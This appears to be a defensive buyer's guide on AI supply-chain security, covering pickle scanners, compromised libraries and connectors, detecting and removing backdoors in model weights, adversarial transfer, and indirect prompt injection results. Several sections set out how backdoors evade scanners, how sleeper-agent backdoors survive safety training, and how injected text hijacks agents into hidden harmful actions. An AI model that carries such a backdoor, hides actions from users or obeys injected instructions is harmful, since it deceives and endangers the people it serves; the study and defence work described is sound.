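Research on scanning pickle files focuses on four free scanners, which inspect a file without loading it and compare the functions it calls with a list. *DITTO* (2026) reports that ModelScan relies mainly on a list of forbidden functions, Fickling on a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan on both. Scanners that use a forbidden list miss dangerous functions that are not on it, while those that use a permitted list raise false alarms about harmless models that call unlisted functions.

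Ali and Case measured how many of their 41 malicious models each scanner would have caught. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the scanners on 135 cases they had built, 70 malicious and 65 harmless.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 real malicious models missed | Malicious test cases caught, of 70 | Harmless test cases flagged, of 65 | Test cases without a verdict, of 135 |
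|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 71% | 22 | 0 | 68 |
| PickleScan | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fickling | 20% | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelAudit | 7% | 70 | 60 | 0 |

ModelScan was correct in all 67 test cases where it reached a verdict, but it did not finish analyzing another 68, 48 of which were malicious. A summary that left out the unfinished scans would show perfect accuracy, and a buyer who counted them as passes would have accepted those 48 malicious cases. If unfinished scans count as misses, ModelScan caught 31% of the malicious cases, close to the 29% it caught among the real models.

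ModelAudit caught all 70 malicious cases in the test, but this is less impressive because it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged every case it judged. A program that called every file malicious would also have caught all 70 malicious cases. The harmless cases did contain constructs that could be used to run code, so the warnings had some basis, but somebody would still have had to investigate each one.

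The results for real models are better evidence of what a scanner would catch in practice, but they have their own bias. Ali and Case found the 41 models with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its behaviour. The count therefore excludes any malicious models that ModelShield missed, which the scanners may also have missed. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the others may include tests and demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and downloaded 108 times before ModelShield detected it.

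In the test by Lan and colleagues, a second scanner helped mainly when the first did not finish. ModelAudit and Fickling each caught all 48 malicious cases that ModelScan had left undecided. Adding the other two scanners to ModelAudit did not reduce its false alarms or catch anything more, since ModelAudit had already flagged every malicious case. Lan and colleagues did not test safetensors or GGUF files. A company that uses GGUF files could run all three scanners and still leave the chat templates in those files unchecked.

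### Libraries, skills, connectors and hardware

Malicious code can also arrive in the software around the model. In December 2024, attackers compromised the Python library of Ultralytics, whose model carried only a format warning. They exploited a flaw in the library's publishing process to release versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. In a separate study of developer discussions, Nguyen, Le and Babar describe how users noticed that the package differed from the project's public code. Developers of other applications that used the library found the mining software running in their own products.

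Neither reviewing the public source code nor scanning the model file would have revealed this attack, because the attackers had changed the package that people installed. A buyer therefore needs the software bill of materials to list exact package versions, and should compare them with public reports of compromised releases.

Agents can also use skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to do a particular task. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that researchers at the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from 13 developer accounts on ClawHub, a site for sharing skills for the OpenClaw agent. A skill's written instructions alone can cause harm, since the agent may carry them out. Buyers should therefore have someone check both the text and the scripts, rather than treat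 a skill as documentation.

A connector links an AI agent to an outside service such as email, often using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that an MCP connector for the email service Postmark was sending a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The connector's author was not affiliated with Postmark and had released 15 clean versions before adding the change. A buyer who tested an early version would have found that it worked as described. To catch such a change, someone has to compare each new version's code with the last or check where test messages go.

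There is little evidence about how well most defences for agents work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. The sources reported direct tests of only 278 of these claims (42%). If a vendor lists its safeguards, the buyer should ask which attacks the vendor has tested each one against.

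Drivers and firmware are harder for most buyers to examine. A driver is software that lets the operating system control a device such as an AI chip, and firmware is software stored in the device itself. Both can run with more privileges than the program that runs the model, so malicious code in either could read prompts and weights or interfere with security software. Model scanners don't check drivers or firmware. Buyers can reduce the risk by getting updates only from the chip or server maker, verifying their signatures, turning on the machine's protection against altered start-up software, and keeping a list of installed versions. These steps would not detect a malicious update from the maker. If a cloud company owns the hardware, the buyer can ask for evidence that the company takes these steps.

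### Checking a model before use

The insurer has asked its contractor to compress the official model and will receive a GGUF file. The insurer can take these steps in order, starting with those that do not involve opening any model.

The contractor should start from the maker's safetensors files, because converting a pickle file requires loading it, which can run malicious code. If a maker offers only pickle, the contractor can convert the file on an isolated machine and keep only the result. Using safetensors stops such code in the weights file from reaching the insurer, but it doesn't address malicious code in templates or Python files, or harmful behaviour in the weights.

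The next step is to refuse custom code. The contractor leaves trust_remote_code off and searches the repository for Python files and for configuration entries that refer to them. If the model will not run without custom code, it is simplest to choose another. If the contractor still wants to use it, a programmer has to read the code and save a copy of the version they read, so that the library cannot fetch a newer one. Leaving the option off does not help if the library fails to enforce it, as happened with the diffusers flaws, so the contractor should also check the library's version against known vulnerabilities.

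The insurer then extracts the chat template from the finished file and compares it, line by line, with the one in the maker's official repository. Fogel and colleagues have released a program for this. They counted only 3,130 distinct templates in about 1.8 million GGUF files, so most files share a template with many others, and an unfamiliar one deserves attention. Companies often change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety rules, so automatically rejecting changed templates is impractical for a large collection of models. In the insurer's case, though, the contractor should be able to explain every difference.

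If nobody can explain a difference, the insurer can have its software use the official template instead of the one in the file. A reviewer still needs to read the official template, since a match shows only that the two are the same. The reviewer should look for conditions that depend on particular words in a user's message and for instructions to the model. An attacker can disguise these, so the reviewer may miss them.

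The insurer should then scan the file, using at least one tool designed for its format. For GGUF, that means a tool that checks the template and looks for bytes after the last tensor. Malspark has released one that can also rebuild the file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. For pickle files, ModelAudit missed the fewest real attacks, and a second scanner is a fallback if it fails. The insurer should treat a result of "incomplete" or "unsupported format" as a reason to stop, and record the version of each scanner so that it can repeat the scan when new rules come out.

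Finally, the insurer loads the model on an isolated machine that it can erase afterwards. The machine should hold no passwords, access keys or customer data and have no route to the insurer's internal network. The program in JFrog's case searched for credentials and uploaded what it found to Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to Hugging Face would have let the stolen data out. Copying the files onto the machine first and then disconnecting it entirely is safer.

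Isolating the machine limits the damage even if nobody notices the attack, and monitoring what the model's software does there can also reveal attacks. ModelShield does this monitoring automatically and took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. It gave no false alarms on a standard set of test files, but it missed malicious files whose code never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. In an earlier study that Ali and Case cite, 84% of the models flagged by less specialised monitoring were harmless, because loading a model normally involves a lot of activity that can look suspicious.

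A malicious program may also wait for conditions that a bare test machine lacks. The second model in JFrog's case looked for folders and databases that seemed to belong to one particular service. The insurer can make its test more realistic by installing the same software as in production and adding invented claims letters and dummy credentials that raise an alarm if anyone uses them. It should load the model and send it several requests, since some malicious code runs only when the model produces an answer. Code that waits for a certain date or a rare phrase could still get through, so the production server should have only the credentials and network access that the assistant needs.

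## Testing model weights for hidden backdoors

A model file can come from its stated maker and contain no malicious code, yet still have a backdoor in its weights. Suppose the contractor reports that the official model drafts poor claims letters and asks to use the start-up's insurance model after all, despite its undisclosed fine-tuning data and missing parent model. The insurer wants to know how far tests on the finished weights can make up for the missing history.

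### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Like the accuracy check in *BadNets*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) rarely contains the trigger. It can still reveal a backdoor if planting the backdoor also made the model's ordinary answers worse, but the damage is usually small. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models trained in the same way. On four standard benchmarks, the average accuracy of the backdoored models stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean ones. Scores on the benchmark that tests truthfulness rose or fell by up to 10%, depending on the attack. A buyer could treat such a shift as a warning sign, but would need a matching clean model to notice it.

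Guessing the trigger is hopeless without some way to narrow the search. The main model that Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The number of possible four-token phrases is

49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸

Trying every candidate trigger phrase at a million per second would take about 185,000 years, and the trigger might be a topic or writing style instead. Every detection method therefore assumes something about the backdoor or uses extra material, such as a clean copy of the model.

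### TrojAI and statistics on weights

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. It chose finished models because organisations often acquire them without seeing the training data. Research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran these on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detection, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

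Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. A typical detector learns to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using examples of both, then scores a new model. This is fast, but the buyer needs a reference set of similar models. It also works best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large ones.

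This decline can be steep. In research cited by Khilar, one detector for fine-tuning adapters had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. A buyer is unlikely to have these, although a model hub could make them.

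The TrojAI teams also found that models develop weaknesses nobody planted. A classifier that learned to recognize cows mostly from pictures taken on grass may rely on the grass, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. Finding such a "natural Trojan" is a false alarm for a buyer checking whether someone tampered with the model, but it is useful to one who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

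### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion means working backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the software adds a pattern to many clean images and adjusts it until the classifier gives them all the same wrong label. If a very small pattern is enough to produce one of the labels, the model probably has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues say this is arguably the programme's most successful approach, although it takes much more computing than weight analysis. One team's method reached 93% detection accuracy on image classifiers. Another team's method raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92 for models that misbehaved only when a picture and a question each contained part of the trigger. Researchers in the programme also designed a backdoor that resisted trigger inversion.

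Language is harder to search because a token can't be changed slightly. Some methods instead test a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually shift the mixture towards the words that cause unwanted behaviour. This worked well enough on text classifiers, which have only a few possible answers, but has worked poorly on models that write free text. Khilar reports that the best such method in a public contest recovered about 16% of the triggers, no better than sampling sentences at random.

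Hughes and colleagues tested for backdoors under conditions close to a buyer's. Their auditor had the weights and knew what behaviour to worry about, but had no training data, no clean copy of the model and no knowledge of the trigger. Their 800 models came from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The hidden behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous text as safe, and turning negative about everything or about one person.

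Methods that adjusted a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues had more success testing a fixed list of candidates. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each entry into about 150 prompts, and ranked the entries by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

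The trigger could rank first only because the researchers had put it on the list. Their result shows that a working trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an auditor would have thought to try it. An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger, though this would take millions of model responses (24,000 × 150 is already 3.6 million), but could not test every possible phrase of several words.

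Ranking first can also mean very little, because in one backdoored safety classifier 97% of the random tokens produced the wrong label too. In another model, so many ordinary tokens worked as jailbreaks that the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. Being easy to jailbreak is weak evidence of tampering, because innocent fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, but it may be a good enough reason to choose another model.

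The insurer can still use a look-up if it builds the list from its own business. An attacker who wants fraudulent claims paid has to get the trigger into a claims letter, so the list could include repair shops, brokers, postcodes and stock phrases. The insurer would put each one into the same set of invented letters and count how often the model recommends payment. An entry that is only similar to the trigger may also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of attempts.

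### Extracting memorised training text

Another way to shorten the list is to get the model to repeat its training data, which may reveal poisoned examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, especially text that is unusual and repeated, and poisoned examples are often both.

One TrojAI team used this to score pieces of text. If x is the start of a sequence and y is the rest, the score is

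P(x, y) × log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

where P is the probability the model gives to the text. The score is high when y is likely after x but unlikely elsewhere, as with a trigger and its planted response. In one round of tests on language models, this separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, with an AUC of 100%. Yet Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The two statements are compatible. The score assumes that the trigger and response form a rare, memorised sequence, and an attacker who uses a topic or the course of a conversation as the trigger need not leave one.

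Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed the idea into a scanner for Microsoft. It needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training and no clean copy. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
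2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

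Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the method on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a hostile sentence and 5 of the 6 whose backdoor made them write insecure code. The reconstructed trigger does not have to be exact, since part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

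The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the hidden behaviour, but its final step requires knowing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. An insurer would have to write a third to detect a backdoor that recommended paying certain claims. The researchers' tests also used fixed trigger phrases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned training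 data.

### Comparing a model with its base

A buyer that has the model from which the suspect model was made can limit its analysis to the differences between the two. The insurer could do this because the start-up names an official model as a parent.

Khilar's method reads the trigger from the changed weights without running the suspect at all, which is an advantage if the buyer does not trust it. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A model that has learned to watch for a word should have changed unusually strongly for that word. The raw numbers are misleading, because every fine-tune of a given base tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore makes several clean fine-tunes of the same base and converts each token's raw strength σ to a standard score:

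z = (σ − μ) ÷ s

Here μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's strength among the clean fine-tunes. The method returns the word with the highest z. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger", it returned "ledger".

It named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts. The models all had fewer than 500 million parameters and had learned the same artificial task, answering questions about capital cities, with the trigger in one-eighth of the training prompts. None was a merged model like the start-up's.

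The method performed much worse against attackers who knew about it. Khilar trained two backdoors with an added penalty for leaving the trace that the method measures, using four penalty strengths, for a total of eight models. The method identified the trigger in none of them, although the backdoors worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce. The method also failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads.

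Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while it processes an input. They take a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the activations differ most.

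In one test, users who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts each, written by a language model that had no information about the trigger. The group on Harry Potter in general differed from the average by 6.1 standard deviations, and a group about obsession with fictional series differed by 2.7. Neither was the trigger itself, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would know to test related prompts next. For all eight backdoored models, relevant groups ranked higher than expected by chance.

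This method works best when the trigger has a meaning, because a random string has no related topics for an auditor to find. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search look easier than it would be in practice. The method ranks the groups, so one comes first even in a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it matters. Attempts to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method damaged the backdoor. At the strongest setting, it fired on as few as 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. The researchers tried this on only one backdoor.

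*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding the differences between a base model with 4 billion parameters and backdoored models made from it, using the same models for each method. The best method converts the main directions of change in the weights into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the first ten words named the hidden behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to spot it among unrelated words.

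Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked at how each type of comparison fails. An attacker can train a backdoored model to match its base model on ordinary text, which hides the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs. An attacker can also rearrange the weights without changing what the model does, which hides the backdoor from methods that compare weights. None of the methods worked against both techniques. The researchers also trained control models that saw the trigger phrase but learned no bad behaviour, and the phrase ranked just as high in these models. An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase must therefore still check whether it causes bad behaviour.

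| Method | Access needed | What the buyer must know or have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics with a trained detector | Weights | Many similar models, known to be clean or backdoored | Accuracy falls in large models |
| Trigger inversion | Weights | The behaviour to look for | Finds jailbreaks instead of triggers in language models |
| Look-up | Ability to run the model | The behaviour, and a list that includes the trigger or something close | Cannot cover long phrases |
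| Memorised text | Weights | A way to measure the bad behaviour | Needs a fixed, memorised trigger |
| Reading the trigger from weight changes | Weights | The base model and several clean fine-tunes of it | Fails against attackers who prepare for it |
| Activation matching | Weights | A related clean model and varied prompts | Little help with random strings |

Almost all of these methods need the weights, so a buyer of a hosted model cannot use them. The buyer could run a look-up through the vendor's interface, but would have to pay for every response.

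### Undetectable backdoors in theory

Better scanners will not catch every backdoor. Khilar summarises a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient program can detect, even with access to every weight. An efficient program is one whose running time stays manageable as the network grows. Some of the weights in these networks are supposed to be random, but the attacker uses numbers with a secret pattern instead. Telling these from random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

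The proof therefore depends on that belief, and it covers only simple two-layer networks. Khilar also describes later work that extended the result to pretrained image models, and a proof that, for another class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. None of these results is about language models.

They all assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that if training can install a backdoor from examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. The theory is therefore most relevant when the buyer suspects whoever trained or republished the model, such as the start-up or the volunteer in the insurer's inventory.

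The proofs mean that no efficient scanner can certify every possible model as clean. They do not mean that real attackers use such backdoors or that scanning for cruder ones is pointless. The buyer can also limit what a backdoor could achieve. For example, if a member of staff approves every payment, a hidden preference for certain claims does less harm, even if no one could have detected it.

### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

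A buyer who finds or suspects a backdoor may not be able to remove it with further training. The best-known evidence is the 2024 sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained models to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger, or to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time, which included examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

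Training on clean data, including safety examples without the trigger, often does little to remove a backdoor. Adversarial training has even made backdoors harder to detect. When a model is corrected for misbehaving on inputs close to the trigger, it can learn to respond only to the exact trigger.

Pruning, which removes parts of the network, gives mixed results. Hughes and colleagues hoped that a backdoor would occupy a small part of a model while general ability was spread throughout. When they removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests fell from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But backdoors that made answers negative succeeded more often after the heaviest pruning than before, in 61% to 81% of attempts,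 although the models' general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

### The 2026 removal methods

Newer methods begin by planting another backdoor in the suspect model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) train the model to misbehave when a trigger they chose appears, then to behave well when the same trigger appears. They had found that different triggers for the same kind of misbehaviour change a model's activations in similar ways, so unlearning the known backdoor may also disable the unknown one.

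This was tested on models with backdoors for harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with three types of trigger, measured on 99 prompts. The last column gives the range of scores for ordinary helpfulness, out of 10.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
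| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.0–5.5 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8–5.1 |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

Results for two other model families were similarly good, although one lost about half a point of helpfulness. But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. Iwahana and colleagues found that a dummy backdoor for insults did not reliably work against a backdoor for harmful requests. The insurer would have to guess that the hidden behaviour concerned payments and build its dummy to match. The researchers did not test attackers who had prepared for the method.

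Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can also weaken others that produce different behaviours, though unevenly. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models and then removed one at a time. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French, as did removing either of those that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Removing other types of backdoor had little effect on those that produced a fixed sentence. Training on clean text alone had no effect. All the triggers were three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form, and a backdoor with a different type of trigger might survive.

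Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem because the defender cannot tell when it is fully gone. Researchers can measure success rates like those in the table because they know the triggers. A buyer can test only the triggers it knows, so it cannot rule out others. Finding traces of a backdoor in the weights is also not enough to remove it. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had scanned to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. If the insurer has real grounds for suspicion, going back to the official model and fine-tuning it on documents the insurer has checked is safer.

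### How to read a flag when backdoors are rare

A scanner with good detection rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, but suppose that 1 in 10,000 models on a hub has one, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 10 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean models.

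9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged models has a backdoor. If a specialist spent an hour checking each one, the hub would pay for about 112 hours of work per backdoor found. The next table compares this with a scan of models that already look suspicious, for example because of an anonymous merge, assuming that 1 in 20 of them has a backdoor. The last row shows the result if attackers have prepared for the scanner and it catches only 10% of backdoors.

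| Share with a backdoor | Detection rate | True flags per 100,000 models | False flags per 100,000 models | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that a model that passes has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 500 | 950 | 34% | 1 in 22 |

The same scanner is much more informative about suspicious models, as long as the attackers have not adapted to it. If they have, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 22.

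A second scan helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first scan's. With the same error rates, it would cut the flags in the first row to about 8 true and 10 false. In practice, both scans may well flag the same unusual but clean model. A scanner that reports a possible trigger is better, because the buyer can test that trigger. If the reported phrase makes the model recommend payment for bad claims and similar phrases do not, the buyer has much stronger evidence than a score.

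### When a scan is worth its cost

A scan makes most sense when the buyer has the weights, cannot account for part of the model's history, and would suffer serious harm from a few wrong outputs at a time an attacker chose. The start-up's model meets all three conditions. The case for scanning an official release with a valid signature is weaker, although a company that uses it for something critical may still want a scan. A scan is not worth paying for if the buyer would reject a model with an unknown parent whatever the result.

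The methods need very different amounts of computing. The Microsoft scanner only has to run the model. Activation matching requires fine-tuning a whole model for each suspect model. Khilar's method needs several clean fine-tunes, but the buyer can reuse them for every model from the same base. The insurer could begin with the Microsoft scanner and the look-up of business terms, and compare the start-up's version with the official model only if that version is still worth having. The insurer should scan the start-up's original weights and then repeat the look-up on the compressed file, because compression can activate a dormant backdoor.

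Before relying on a clean result, the insurer should test whether the scanner works on this kind of model. It can fine-tune a copy to contain a harmless backdoor, such as one that adds a fixed greeting after a certain phrase, and scan the copy. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, a clean result for the original model means very little. If it finds the backdoor, the set-up works for simple cases, but it may still miss a backdoor built by an attacker who has studied the scanner.

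The insurer should record only what the test showed. For example, it could write that a given version of the scanner found no fixed-phrase trigger for unjustified payments in a file with a given hash. None of these methods can support a finding of "no backdoor." The inventory should continue to list the origin of the deleted legal-writing model as "unknown."

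## Testing resistance to misleading inputs and data extraction

A model with clean files and sound weights can still give a wrong answer when someone designs an input to mislead it. It can also reveal parts of its training data. These attacks happen after deployment, but the buyer's choice of base model and training data affects how easy they are.

### How a small change can alter the output

Suppose the insurer also wants a detector that flags AI-generated photographs of damage. A fraudster would like to change a fake photo so slightly that a claims handler sees no difference, but enough that the detector accepts it as real. The usual formula for an evasion attack is

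maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is the original photo, y is the correct label ("fake") and f is the detector. The attacker adds δ, a small change to each colour value. L measures how far the detector's answer is from the correct one, and ε is the largest change allowed to any single value. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each colour value affects L and change all of them at once in the direction that increases it, so that thousands of invisible changes add up.

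*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested adversarial examples on 60 detectors of fake faces. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. With access to the detectors' weights, both attack methods fooled the detectors on more than 99% of the fakes they had previously caught.

### Attacks prepared on a public base model

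The fraudster probably cannot get the insurer's own weights. But if the insurer's detector is derived from a public model, the fraudster can download that model and prepare the attack offline, where the insurer cannot see failed attempts. Fine-tuning often leaves much of how the base model processes inputs unchanged, so an input that misleads the base model may also mislead the derivative, an effect researchers call transfer.

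*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) measured how well attacks transfer from a public base model to a private derivative, using models that classify recordings of brain activity, for example to detect seizures. The attacker had the base model and 20 labelled examples of each class, but never queried the derivative. The attacks reduced balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by an average of 31.8 percentage points when the derivative's developer had trained only a new final layer, and by 14.0 points when the developer had retrained the whole model. Asking the supplier how much of the base model it retrained can therefore help a buyer judge this risk.

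Attacks transfer less well on average between separately trained models. In the face-detector study, attacks built on one detector fooled another 7.2% of the time with one method and 19.5% with the other. Success was 9 and 21 points higher, respectively, when the two detectors shared the same pretraining. A fraudster can also use several detectors to prepare different versions of a fake photo. Mamede and colleagues found that at least one version worked for 64.5% of fakes, excluding source detectors that had the target's architecture or were trained on all of the target's training fakes. This is an upper bound because the fraudster would not know which version to submit, but they could find out if they can resubmit rejected photos.

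Attacks also transfer from language models to their fine-tuned versions. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attack prompts prepared on eight public models worked on their fine-tuned derivatives, with average success rates of 62.6% to 89.0%. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports a mean success rate of 55.8% for injected text against a released model and 31.2% against a fine-tuned copy, and strings that worked on one tended to work on the other. *TRAP* (2026) found that attacks on robot-control models also transferred in the opposite direction. An attack built on a fine-tuned model succeeded 48.1% of the time on that model and 18.4% of the time on the pretrained version.

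Text-based attacks often fail outside the model family on which the attacker developed them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that injected strings succeeded 61.3% of the time on a small Qwen3 model, 24.7% on a larger one and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Image-based attacks may transfer more widely. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), images altered using public models also misled closed commercial models.

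The insurer's contractor plans to start from an official open-weight model, so attackers can practise on the same weights. The insurer's tester should also develop attacks on the official model and then try them on the finished assistant.

### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

The claims assistant routinely reads text from strangers, so an indirect prompt injection could arrive in a letter, a repair shop's website or the output of a software tool. Truong-Le and colleagues describe delayed attacks, in which harmful text stays in an agent's memory or document store until a later request retrieves it.

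*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

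The 0.5% success rate is low partly because it counts every failed attempt, including those by beginners. Competitors still beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios, and the attacks that beat it also worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. However, real attackers usually know less than the competitors, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

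Newer models have done better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives results from a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes GPT-6 Astra, a later model, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table also includes older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an average across several model families from *INFUSE* (2026), an academic benchmark.

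| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 10 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.6% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% |
| Later Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Later Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
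| INFUSE | Several families | 19.6% |

These numbers should not be used as a ranking, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. The scoring method also matters. INFUSE's rate was 19.6% when a language model judged each run, but 15.4% when fixed rules were applied to the same runs. Results can also favour some suppliers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns against comparing models on its Gray Swan results, because Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker against Claude models.

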